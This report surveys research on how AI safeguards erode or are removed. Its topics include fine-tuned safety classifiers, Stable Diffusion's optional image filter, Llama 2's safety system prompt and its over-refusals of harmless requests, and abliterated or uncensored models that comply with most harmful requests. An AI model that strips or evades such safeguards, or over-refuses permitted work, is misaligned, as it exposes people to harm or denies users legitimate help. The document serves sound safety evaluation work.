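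The training data limit what the experiment can show, even if its measurements are right. The paper is about companies that specialise a guard for medicine, law or their own policies. Such a company would normally train the guard on medical or legal messages with the correct verdicts. Alpaca has no verdicts, so the experiment is closer to training the guard for a different task and then testing whether it can still do its original one. A finding that this breaks the classifier would be useful, since people do sometimes train on the wrong data, but it would be weak evidence about careful specialisation.

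### Did Granite Guardian's training run fail?

Granite Guardian's measurements after fine-tuning are suspiciously uniform. The distance between classes, the Fisher score and CKA are all 0.00, as is the average cosine similarity between the old and new points, which measures whether they lie in the same direction from the origin. The other two classifiers received the same training, at a modest learning rate, and none of their measurements fell to zero.

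A classifier that had only lost the ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones should still represent a question about poison differently from a question about geography. The average representations of harmful and harmless prompts would probably remain at least slightly apart. Even if every prompt produced the same point, its similarity to the original points would be unlikely to be exactly zero.

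A numerical failure would explain all four zeros. Training can break down if a calculation produces a value too large for the computer's number format. The model's outputs then become invalid, and some analysis programs replace invalid values with zeros. If the fine-tuned points were all zeros, the distance, the Fisher score, CKA and the similarity would all be zero, and the model would print nonsense that matched no keyword.

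A plot in the version that an AAAI symposium published in June 2026 counts against this. Hossain and colleagues plot the same layer there, and the distance between the classes falls from 20.39 to 0.04. Because the distance isn't zero, the fine-tuned model in that plot was still producing valid numbers. The plot may come from a different run or use a different calculation, because its other distances don't match the table either. It gives 2.80 for the repaired model, or 14% of the original distance, while the table gives 11.36, or 93%.

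A failed run or an error in the analysis seems more likely than genuine forgetting, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell which happened, and the researchers did not release the damaged weights. They don't discuss whether the run might have failed, and they treat the incoherent outputs as a sign that the safety geometry collapsed.

If the run did fail, the repair's best result, Granite's recovery to 75%, would instead show that the second run didn't break down, perhaps because the penalty kept the numbers in a normal range. Preventing a breakdown could be useful, but a lower learning rate might also do that.

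If the fine-tuned points were all zeros, the reported movement of 48.64 must equal the average length of the original points along the safety directions. Anyone can check this fairly easily by estimating that length from IBM's published weights with a similar set of prompts. Repeating the training would be an even better test, and it is practical because the classifier and Alpaca are both public and the researchers needed only one graphics processor. There is no known replication.

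### Retraining on moderation data

Other groups have retrained safety classifiers without a collapse, although they used moderation data. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest before-and-after comparison in *UniGuard*. They retrained Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small classifier that checks prompts and responses, to recognise the same harms in other formats, such as the record of an AI agent's actions.

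The researchers took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and presented them in up to five formats, including conversations and agent records. They trained the classifier to give the correct label and to represent different versions of one case similarly. They also penalised it for being too confident or too hesitant when its verdicts varied between formats. The classifier's F1 score on a test of agent records rose from 9.8 to 66.4 out of 100.

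On eight tests of ordinary prompts and responses, F1 fell by an average of only 0.35 points, and by about 1 point at most. The accuracy of the classifier's confidence scores also barely changed on average, which matters to developers who set their own blocking threshold. But six of the eight tests belong to collections that also supplied training cases, so the training in effect included some replay. F1 also changed little on the other two tests, falling by 0.7 points on one and rising by 0.1 on the other. Pham and colleagues don't report miss rates for these tests, so the miss rate could have changed by more than F1 did.

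It also seems possible to retrain a guardrail repeatedly without much loss of general performance. Yang and colleagues updated their own small guardrail to resist one kind of attack after another, and its F1 on ordinary prompts varied by only 0.4 points. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that a 1.7-billion-parameter guardrail made by the security company Sangfor kept its general screening ability through six rounds of retraining. Some of them work for Sangfor, so an independent test would be useful.

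Unlike Alpaca, their training data are half harmful and half harmless, with about 4,000 examples per round. When the team adds a new category such as help with gambling, the harmless examples also concern gambling but ask for something legitimate, such as advice that discourages it. If the harmless examples were about unrelated subjects, the guardrail could label every example correctly by flagging any mention of gambling. Ming and colleagues also found that, on a new threat, the guardrail usually either missed most of the harmful messages or blocked most of the harmless ones on the same subject, so they adjust each batch to correct the more common error.

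*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) cites earlier research showing that training a model on a new threat can make it worse at detecting old ones. It recommends leaving existing classifiers unchanged and training a separate one for each new threat, with another model to decide which classifier checks each message. This protects the old classifiers, but a harmful message can still get through if it goes to the wrong one.

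### A decisive test

A better experiment would run each classifier in the prompt format it was built for and read its labels. It should report miss rates and false-alarm rates, and count outputs with no valid label separately. It should also vary the training data, since different kinds could cause different kinds of damage.

| Training data | What a higher miss rate would show |
|---|---|
| General instructions, such as Alpaca | Unrelated training damages the classifier |
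| Moderation examples from a new field, with both labels | Ordinary specialisation damages it |
| Moderation examples that are all labelled safe | The classifier has learned to print "safe" by default |
| Examples from the new field mixed with older safety examples | Replay isn't enough to prevent the damage |

The all-safe condition is probably the most realistic danger for a small organisation. A charity may have thousands of ordinary user messages but very few harmful ones, and a classifier trained only on the ordinary ones can get a perfect score by never flagging anything.

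The researchers would also need to repeat each training run several times with different random choices. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that seemingly trivial changes in fine-tuning can considerably shift chat models' safety scores. If Granite Guardian collapsed in one run out of five, the problem would be unstable training. If it collapsed in all five without any invalid numbers, the specialization hypothesis would look much stronger.

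The test messages should include some from outside the field used for training. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) examined small prompt classifiers that performed poorly on attempts to get around safeguards, flagged many harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, and lost 8 to 23 points of accuracy on prompts written in capitals. These problems did not show up in their accuracy on the kind of data they were trained on.

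The number of messages needed depends on the original classifier's miss rate. Llama Guard missed 28% of plain unsafe prompts in the *AdaptiveGuard* test. At that rate, and for a margin of 5 points, the formula in the first section gives about 620 harmful messages, 31 times as many as Hossain and colleagues used to count refusals.

To find out why a safety classifier got worse, researchers could train a simple linear classifier on its internal representations after fine-tuning. If the linear classifier separated new harmful and harmless prompts as well as before, the information would still be there and only the safety classifier's verdicts would need fixing. Researchers could then compare the proposed penalty with replay and with a lower learning rate, while checking that each version had learned its new task.

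The effect of a broken classifier also depends on the program around it. If the program blocks a message only when the classifier prints "unsafe", a classifier that prints nonsense lets everything through, and the operator may not notice for weeks. If the program delivers a message only when the classifier prints "safe", the same classifier blocks everything, and users complain within minutes. The second design is the better choice for developers who plan to retrain a classifier, although it can't catch one that has learned to print "safe" every time.

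## Safety defaults that copies can omit: Stable Diffusion's image filter and Llama 2's system prompt

Retraining can break a classifier, but people who copy an AI system can also leave a guardrail out. Stable Diffusion, an open model that makes images from written descriptions, was released in August 2022 with a separate filter for sexual images. When Meta released its open chat model Llama 2 in July 2023, it recommended a system prompt with safety instructions. Both guardrails were defaults that applied unless someone chose otherwise. Many distributions of Stable Diffusion omitted the filter, and Meta soon stopped recommending the prompt as a default.

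### How the image filter decides

CompVis (2022), the research group that published Stable Diffusion, added the filter's weights to the model's files on 20 August 2022. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the huge collection of web images used to train the model includes adult material, so anyone who builds a product on the model needs to add further safeguards.

The filter checks each image after Stable Diffusion has finished it.

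1. A model called CLIP turns the image into a vector, a long list of numbers. CLIP learned from pictures with captions, so a picture and a phrase that describes it tend to get similar vectors.
2. The filter compares the image's vector *x* with a stored vector *c* for each unwanted concept. It calculates their cosine similarity, (*x* · *c*) / (|*x*| |*c*|), which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
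3. Each concept has its own threshold, which the developers set by hand. If the similarity exceeds the threshold for any unwanted concept, the filter flags the image.
4. The program replaces a flagged image with a black one.

If a concept's threshold were 0.20, the filter would black out a beach photograph with a similarity of 0.21 but not one with 0.19. Bumblebee, a software library that reimplements the filter, lists 17 unwanted concepts and three sensitive ones. One match is enough to block an image, so small error rates add up. If each of the 17 checks wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless images, and the errors were independent, the filter would block about 8% of them. According to a comment in the original code, which Boykis (2022) discusses, a stricter setting blocks more harmless images.

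The filter contains vectors for the concepts it checks for, but not the words behind them. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, an addition to the model card, natolambert explained that CompVis hid the words to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. One user replied that people might want at least broad hints, to be sure that the filter caught certain things and to know whether it was hiding too much. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, by Rando, Paleka and colleagues, found that the filter targets sexual content and ignores violence, and argued that the poor documentation made it hard for users to understand the filter's limits or improve it. Many sections of the filter's own model card, *stable diffusion safety checker* by Ozoani, contain only "More information needed".

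### Why people ran the model without it

Stable Diffusion's image filter was optional in Diffusers, Hugging Face's software for running image models. The program returns a flag with each image, and Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion* says these flags are empty if no check took place. The model card said the model was intended to be used with the filter. In *Lesson 9 official topic*, a forum thread for a programming course, one member advised turning the filter off only for experiments and research, and never in a service or demonstration open to the public. Offering public access without the filter might also breach the model's licence.

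People complained mainly about false alarms. In *NSFW for chest xrays*, a discussion on Hugging Face, people reported that the filter flagged medical images and even CompVis's own example prompt, an astronaut riding a horse on Mars. One reply conceded that the filter "is not great". Boykis describes a blocked picture of a dolphin. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), which develops an alternative to the filter, did not use the filter in its experiments because of the high false-alarm rate, but describes it as suitable for warning users and hiding possibly inappropriate images. None of these reports gives a measured false-alarm rate.

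Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct, because Stable Diffusion sometimes generates nudity even when the prompt is harmless. Patrick Schramowski, who worked on *Safe Latent Diffusion*, told the conference magazine CVPR Daily that the prompt "Asian woman" might unexpectedly produce a blocked image. A user who sees only a black square can't tell whether the filter or the image model made the mistake.

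The filter's file is also large, at 1.22 gigabytes on the page where CompVis published Stable Diffusion 1.4, or about half that in a more compact format. It makes up roughly 22% of the complete copy of version 1.5 that ybelkada uploaded, which is 5.48 gigabytes. The delay it adds is probably less of a problem, because the filter runs once per image while the image model typically runs dozens of times.

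### What later versions and copies contain

There is no known count of how many copies of Stable Diffusion include the filter. Some do, including a version that OpenVINO converted to the format of its toolkit for running models on ordinary hardware. A copy's documentation isn't reliable evidence of whether it includes the filter, because uploaders copy the documentation too. For example, the model card for the re-upload *stable diffusion v1 5* repeats the original statement about intended use, which would be there whether or not the files included the filter.

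Stable Diffusion 2 apparently came without the filter. On 24 November 2022, Hugging Face merged patrickvonplaten's change to the model's files, *Make sure warning is not displayed for safety checker*, so that users of the new version would no longer see a warning about the filter. According to Stability AI's *Stable Safety*, the company removes unsafe images from the training data of the versions it develops alone. A downloader can't remove this protection by leaving out a file, but fine-tuning on new images could teach the model what the company removed. Stability AI also filters prompts and images in its own online services.

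*Safe Latent Diffusion* proposed another way to avoid a separate filter. It steers the model away from nudity, violence and other unwanted content at each step of making an image, without retraining. *So you want to add AI image generation to your website?*, a thread for developers, recommended the method because users don't expect a black square or an error message. Users would also have less reason to turn the method off. However, Hugging Face now lists its version as deprecated and no longer tests it.

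Companies that run models for other people can add a filter themselves. Replicate's *Safety checking* describes one for two newer families of image models, Stability AI's SDXL and Black Forest Labs' Flux. Replicate turns it on for everyone who uses these models or their fine-tuned versions through its website, even if the person who fine-tuned the model never thought about safety. It is optional for developers who connect their own programs, because Replicate accepts that the filter can be too restrictive and that developers may prefer another one.

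### Thousands of models for making deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic artificial image of an identifiable person. Hugging Face's *Diffusers' Ethical Guidelines* list deepfakes and impersonation without consent among the risks of image models. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted the downloadable models for making deepfakes on Hugging Face and Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models.

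They first collected every model on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity", up to December 2024. These 34,439 models had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. About 2,800 users had uploaded the models, and one of them uploaded 975. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted individual women.

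For a closer look, they searched both sites for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in the name and excluded those with few downloads. They then read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 models and labelled each by hand.

| Deepfake models | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

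These add up to 2,081 deepfake models, two fewer than the published total, and 96% of them depicted women. Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of the depicted person's consent in the model cards they examined. The difference between the two sites is hard to interpret because they used different download limits for each site and included only one kind of fine-tuned model from Civitai.

The number of sexual deepfake models is uncertain. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and far fewer had more explicit tags, but Civitai bans sexual depictions of real people, which gives uploaders a reason to hide what a model is for. Some uploaders discouraged users from making sexual images, but Hawkins and colleagues point out that their model descriptions didn't mention any filter or training to prevent it.

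The study can't show how much harm the missing filters caused. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, and did not check which models came with a filter. Most of the "Celebrity" models (80%) are LoRA adapters, small files that adjust a larger model's weights, so whether a filter runs depends mainly on the program the user loads them into. The original filter looks for sexual content and doesn't recognise people, so it would allow a fake picture of a fully clothed politician. If every copy had kept the filter, it might have blocked many of the sexual images but few of the others.

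The sites' rules may matter more here, because a site can reject a model regardless of which safeguards its uploader left out. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed for photorealistic images of minors, which Civitai forbids. Civitai also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making child sexual abuse material. The researchers conclude that active enforcement can be effective and suggest that sites require evidence of consent before hosting a model of a real person.

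### Llama 2's system prompt

Meta published a system prompt with Llama 2 that began "You are a helpful, respectful and honest assistant". In it, Meta also instructed the model to give safe and unbiased answers without harmful or illegal content, and to give an explanation whenever a question made no sense. Anyone who ran the model could leave this text out or write their own.

Users soon complained that Llama 2 refused harmless requests. *Llama We Doing This Again?*, a commentary on the release, called Meta's claim of a 0.05% false refusal rate "clearly very false". Meta acknowledged the complaints and said that overly broad instructions to be cautious can cause such refusals. It recommended no longer using the system prompt by default, but kept it as an example for people who wanted to experiment.

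According to *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), Meta had used the prompt in all the evaluations of the chat model in its technical report, *Llama 2* (2023). A developer who followed Meta's new advice was therefore running a version that the published results didn't cover. The report does advise developers to test the safety of their own applications.

Lyu and colleagues gave Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo school maths problems and 400 harmful requests, with and without Meta's system prompt. GPT-4 rated each response to a harmful request from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

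| Without the prompt → with it | Maths problems solved | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 20.3% → 6.5% | 2.75% → 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.1% → 69.5% | 27.25% → 0.75% |

(Other tables in the paper give 0.75% instead of 0% for Llama 2 with the prompt, a difference of three responses.)

The prompt barely improved Llama 2's safety, because the model already refused nearly all of these requests without it, and it made the model much worse at maths. It greatly improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety and only slightly reduced its performance. Meta's decision looks reasonable on these figures, but a developer who followed the same advice with a different model could remove most of that model's protection.

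### Whether a safety prompt still works after fine-tuning

Lyu and colleagues mainly studied what happens when a well-meaning developer fine-tunes a chat model on harmless data. Developers commonly use the same prompt during and after training, since a model usually performs best on inputs that resemble its training data. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on maths problems, medical conversations and a general collection of instructions called OpenOrca, and GPT-3.5 Turbo on the maths problems. They fine-tuned with and without Meta's safety prompt, then tested each resulting model with and without it on the 400 harmful requests.

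| Harmful responses, by where the prompt appeared | Nowhere | In use only | In training only | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, maths | 11.0% | 1.1% | 6.8% | 18.1% |
| Llama 2, medical conversations | 3.1% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| Llama 2, OpenOrca | 36.3% | 2.5% | 18.5% | 21.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, maths | 22.8% | 4.5% | 36.3% | 27.0% |

The safest choice in every row is to leave the prompt out of training and add it afterwards. With the maths data, the usual practice of using it both during and after training made Llama 2 less safe than never using it. This may be because the training questions are all harmless, so the model learns to answer every question that follows the prompt and then answers harmful requests too. Lyu and colleagues say their understanding of the effect is still "quite limited".

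Leaving the prompt out of training lowered accuracy slightly. The maths-trained Llama 2 solved 30.0% of the problems when the prompt was added only after training, compared with 33.5% when it was also used during training. Stopping the training early did not achieve the same balance of safety and accuracy. Training with Meta's prompt and then switching to a different safety prompt did not help much either.

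Whether the protection persisted depends on how large an increase in harmful responses is acceptable. The Llama 2 versions that received the prompt only during use gave about 0.5 to 2 percentage points more harmful responses than the original model with the prompt. The increase for GPT-3.5 Turbo was 3.75 points, which would exceed a 2-point limit. The OpenOrca increase was 1.75 points, but it comes from a single training run and has a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 3.5, so it isn't clearly within that limit either.

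The researchers also added 2,483 harmful requests with safe answers to the maths data. The share of harmful responses fell to 2.5%, even with the prompt present in both training and use. But the added requests resembled the test requests, so the researchers wrote 100 new test requests that began like a maths problem and ended with a harmful request. The model gave harmful responses to 12% of these with the prompt present in both training and use, and to 4% with it present only in use. All 100 were variations on one harmful request, so the result may not apply to other kinds of harmful request.

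Anyone who downloads a fine-tuned model needs to know which prompt the previous developer trained it with. Adding a safety prompt to the maths-trained Llama 2 lowered the share of harmful responses from 11.0% to 1.1% when the prompt was new to the model, but raised it from 6.8% to 18.1% when the model had trained with that prompt. Laufer and colleagues found that documentation tends to get shorter from one model to the next, so it may not say which prompt was used. Testing the model with and without the safety prompt would show whether the prompt reduces harmful responses.

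Meta's later prompts have had other purposes. yuchenlin pointed out in *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default* that Llama 3.1 automatically receives a system message with its knowledge cut-off and the current date. Another user objected to the hidden addition and wanted people to add such text themselves. According to *Suggested System Prompt*, a copy of Meta's text, the prompt Meta suggested for Llama 4 was intended to reduce false refusals and "preachy" language, whereas the Llama 2 prompt was intended to make the model more cautious.

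### Who pays for a default

Suppose a homework service receives 990 maths problems and 10 harmful requests a day. At the rates that Lyu and colleagues measured before fine-tuning, adding Meta's prompt to Llama 2 would result in about 137 fewer correct answers a day and prevent about one harmful response every four days. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the service would lose about 16 correct answers and prevent two or three harmful responses a day. For each harmful response prevented, it would lose around 500 correct answers with Llama 2 and about six with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most developers would keep the prompt with GPT-3.5 Turbo but drop it with Llama 2.

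The people who decide whether to keep a default don't always bear the consequences. Someone who runs Stable Diffusion at home with the filter on puts up with every black square and the larger download, while a woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake has no say in whether the filter was on. Companies that run public websites have more reason to keep a filter, since an unexpected sexual image would reach their customers. This may be why Replicate turns its filter on for website visitors but lets developers choose whether to use it.

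Reducing false alarms would protect people other than the user, because fewer users would want to run the model without the filter. Stable Diffusion's hidden concepts made false alarms harder to reduce. A hospital whose X-rays were blacked out by the filter could not look up which concept they resembled, so it could not easily correct that concept and keep the rest. With a written policy like OpenAI's, it could add an exception for medical images and leave the other rules in place.

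## Redistributed chat models with weakened or removed safety training

People can weaken a chat model's safety training by changing the weights, though they can't leave it out as they can Stable Diffusion's filter. Thousands of altered copies are now public, many with names that make the change clear. Developers who fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose may also publish a less safe version without knowing it.

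### A survey of 8,608 repositories

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, tags or documentation suggested that someone had weakened their safety training. As of 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories, excluding image generators and other unrelated models. Most of these repositories hold a single model. They came from 1,303 accounts and made up less than 0.5% of the models on the site. Together they had 43.1 million recorded downloads, compared with 38.4 million for one popular ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

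A few accounts supply most of these downloads, with the top five supplying 60.6% and the top 20 supplying 85.8%. The most active account, which seems to belong to one person, hosts 1,593 of the repositories. More than half of the repositories contain files in a format designed for ordinary computers, and many hold compressed versions of a model also available elsewhere, so there are probably well under 8,608 distinct altered models.

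Sokhansanj tested 20 of the altered models and five unmodified ones with 50 unsafe requests, on subjects such as fraud and election disinformation. A response counted as compliant if it fulfilled all or part of the request. On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests and the altered models with 80.0%. About 3% of the altered models' responses were errors or nonsense. Larger models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones.

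The difference is too large to attribute to the small number of requests, but the 19.2% average for unmodified models depends heavily on one model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's models, complied with 39% of the requests. The other four unmodified models averaged about 14%. DeepSeek's fine-tuning may have accidentally removed some protection, or Alibaba's model may have had little to begin with.

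The choice of judge also matters. GPT-5 classified the responses, and its compliance labels matched Sokhansanj's for 99.7% of a sample of 300. Llama 3.3 70B's labels matched for only 68.3%. Sokhansanj chose GPT-5 because it did best on this sample, and nobody else labelled the responses, so the 99.7% figure may be slightly too high.

### What a keyword search gets wrong

Sokhansanj picked the 20 models from those that appeared to have been altered, favouring large and recent ones from different families. The 80.0% figure therefore doesn't apply to all 8,608 repositories, some of which may hold models that refuse as often as the originals.

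The search terms included "uncensored", "roleplay", "unlock" and "unsafe". A model trained to play characters in a fantasy game would match, as would one whose developer wrote that it would "unlock" better reasoning. A copy of Llama Guard might also match, because it generates text and its documentation uses the word "unsafe". Sokhansanj excluded models listed as classifiers but kept unclear cases.

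The search would miss altered models with ordinary names and descriptions, and anything published only on another site. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes another way to find uncensored models: tracing how people fine-tuned, merged or compressed existing models to make new ones, and which data they used. This could identify a renamed descendant of a known uncensored model if there is enough evidence of its ancestry.

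Differences in search terms also make it hard to measure growth. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 report by the American broadcaster NPR, reports over 6,000 "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. In an abliterated model, someone has edited the weights to suppress refusals. NPR also cites a finding by NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, that these models now outnumber those altered in other ways. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 under three labels for models without safeguards.

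| Count | Date | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| About 600 | 2024 | "Abliterated" models |
| 8,608 | September 2025 | Repositories that match any of a long list of terms |
| Over 6,000 | 2026 | "Abliterated" models |
| Over 6,500 | July 2026 | Models with any of three labels |

Sokhansanj used a much broader search, so the total did not necessarily fall between 2025 and 2026. The tenfold rise since 2024 is better evidence of growth because it compares models with the same label, although some of the rise may reflect a change in what people call their models.

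### The Financial Times test

In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes, using free software and no specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' republication of the report. The Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, also found that an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to requests about chemical attacks, malware and child abuse.

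This was a demonstration, and the newspaper did not report compliance rates or whether the technical answers were correct. The demonstration does show that removing safety training no longer requires much expertise. The software's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. No independent source has confirmed his figures.

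An altered model may agree to help a criminal without giving useful help. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, describes a benchmark by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism that separates a model's willingness to help from the practical value of its help. In the pilot, the abliterated models had almost no guardrails left.

### Do any protections hold?

Developers have tried to make safety training harder to remove. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had specially protected. The team, led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI, presented the work in August 2026. (Saad Hossain's team is separate from the one that fine-tuned safety classifiers on harmless data.)

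The researchers applied nine kinds of modification to each model, two of which were harmless fine-tuning. For each model and modification, they ran 40 trials with different settings. They kept the version that gave the most harmful responses among those whose score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning had dropped by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, they might have selected a model that agreed to everything but could no longer give a sensible answer.

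Harmfulness was scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for responses that were compliant, specific and convincing. All 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of modification. Most of the tests used models with at most 8 billion parameters, but in a smaller experiment, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters scored 0.86 to 0.93.

University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* is a bit misleading in describing all 21 as leading models that the researchers could alter despite built-in safeguards. Eight appear to be base models, which developers publish before training them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so they had few safeguards to remove. Another five are the protected versions of Llama 3 8B. But the eight ordinary chat models all failed too, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the other 13.

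The two protections that did best each had a serious weakness:

- CRL trains a model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless content apart. After harmless fine-tuning, the protected model's average harmfulness was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for ordinary Llama 3 8B. After malicious modifications, both averaged 0.85.
- TAR trains a model against simulated attempts to alter it. It lowered the worst score from 0.88 to about 0.76, but the protected model's score on the general test was only about 0.18 before anyone modified it, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary model. A model this poor at other tasks would attract few users.

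The researchers also applied seven protections themselves, and none resisted the full range of modifications. Some worked better against brief fine-tuning with little harmful data. A protection called Booster, adjusted for this situation, reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after modification from 0.56 to 0.07. Such protections could therefore help a developer whose training data accidentally include some harmful examples, even if they don't stop someone determined to remove the safeguards.

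The experiments measured how much each protection weakened, but not how long it lasted under continued training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. An earlier version of their paper, which the TamperBench team cites, found that developers often claim their protections withstand thousands of training steps, but outside testers break the best ones within several hundred.

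### The safety gap

A developer that tests only the original model learns little about what an altered copy could do. FAR.AI's measure for this is the safety gap, the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate it from two tests. One measures how often the model complies with dangerous requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The other is a multiple-choice test of related knowledge, with questions that are harmless in themselves. They multiply the results:

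effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate.

The safety gap is this figure after removal minus the figure before it.

In the Llama 3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to about 85% for the largest (405 billion). Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while some altered ones complied with up to 95%. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% at both sizes, the gap between the original and altered versions, measured as accuracy times compliance, would be about 0.50 for the smallest model (0.55 × 0.90) and 0.77 for the largest (0.85 × 0.90).

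A more capable open model can therefore be just as safe as its predecessor when it is released but more dangerous once someone alters it. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but they tested only two model families, both now fairly old. They also found that Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published tests of their models' dangerous capabilities with safeguards removed.

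The measure can overstate a model's dangerous capability. Each question has four answer choices, so a model that knew nothing would get about 25% right by guessing. If it complied with 95% of dangerous requests, its effective dangerous capability would be 0.24, even though its answers would be worthless. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the measure will also be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. Some altered models gave noticeably worse answers to ordinary trivia questions, even though their multiple-choice scores had barely changed.

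### Losing safety by accident

People who deliberately remove a model's safeguards usually want others to know. Accidental loss of safeguards is harder to spot because the model looks like any other built for summarising documents or answering medical questions.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues studied this kind of loss in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small chat models, from Meta and Mistral, on two collections of general instructions after removing any safety-related questions. In every case, the model fulfilled a substantially larger share of 440 unsafe requests after fine-tuning.

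The researchers repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines details such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the model from one run fulfilled 73% of the requests and the model from another fulfilled 82%. Scores for a single model also varied when they repeated the test. A 5-point difference may therefore be too small to distinguish two training methods if each was run only once.

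The content of the training data seems to matter more than the training process. When Fraser and colleagues trained Meta's model on answers it had written itself, it lost far less safety than when they trained it on people's answers to the same questions. Its own answers contained little that was new to it, so the training presumably changed it less.

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples and used another AI model to score the safety of its responses during training. The score first fell slowly, from about 5 to 4, while the weights were changing rapidly. It then dropped below 1, although the weights were changing more slowly. If this pattern is common, a developer who tests a model early in training and finds little damage can't assume that the finished model will be safe.

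### Does similar training data do more damage?

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, suggest that a model loses more safety when the fine-tuning data resemble the data from its original safety training. They argue that safety training on a narrow range of examples produces fragile safeguards, which further training on similar material easily disrupts.

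To test this, they gave Llama 2 7B safety training with different sets of examples. Some sets were as similar as possible to the data later used for fine-tuning, some were as different as possible, and some were random. They then fine-tuned each model on harmless data, either the general instructions in Alpaca or the conversation summaries in SAMSum. The table shows the share of harmful responses after fine-tuning.

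| Later training data | Safety examples | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5,000 | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 48.3% | 56.3% | 45.3% |
| SAMSum | 5,000 | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| SAMSum | 1,000 | 55.0% | 48.7% | 47.7% |

The least similar examples gave the best result in every row, but they beat the most similar ones by only 3 to 7 points. The percentages are consistent with a test of 300 requests. With so few requests, the 95% confidence interval for each difference could be as wide as ±8 points. The differences are also smaller than the 9-point gap that Fraser and colleagues saw between two random seeds. In the second row, the random examples did worst, which can't be explained by similarity.

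The 10.33-point difference that Hsiung and colleagues emphasise comes from a version in which they also mixed safety examples into the later training. The amount of safety data had a clearer effect than its similarity to the later training data. When they used the full collection of about 7,700 examples, 32.3% of responses were harmful after training on Alpaca and 29.7% after SAMSum, fewer than with any of the selected sets.

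They also recommend that developers keep their safety training data secret, so that nobody can look for similar data to cause damage. Secrecy would make it harder for well-meaning developers to check whether their own data are risky, and it seems to offer little protection unless the link between similarity and damage turns out to be stronger.

### Why people want models without safeguards

Many people who alter a chat model are tired of having their requests refused. Llama 2 users complained that it refused harmless requests, and NPR reports similar complaints about the major chatbots. If the original developer's rules don't suit a novelist or a doctor, changing the model may be easier than persuading the developer to change the rules.

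Researchers and security specialists have other uses for altered models. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of Alice, told NPR that such models can help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter of NCITE said that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that offers altered models online so that security teams can imitate attackers. Some security firms value these tools, while others prefer to fine-tune models themselves. Open weights also help safety researchers. TamperBench, for example, would have been much harder to carry out on closed models.

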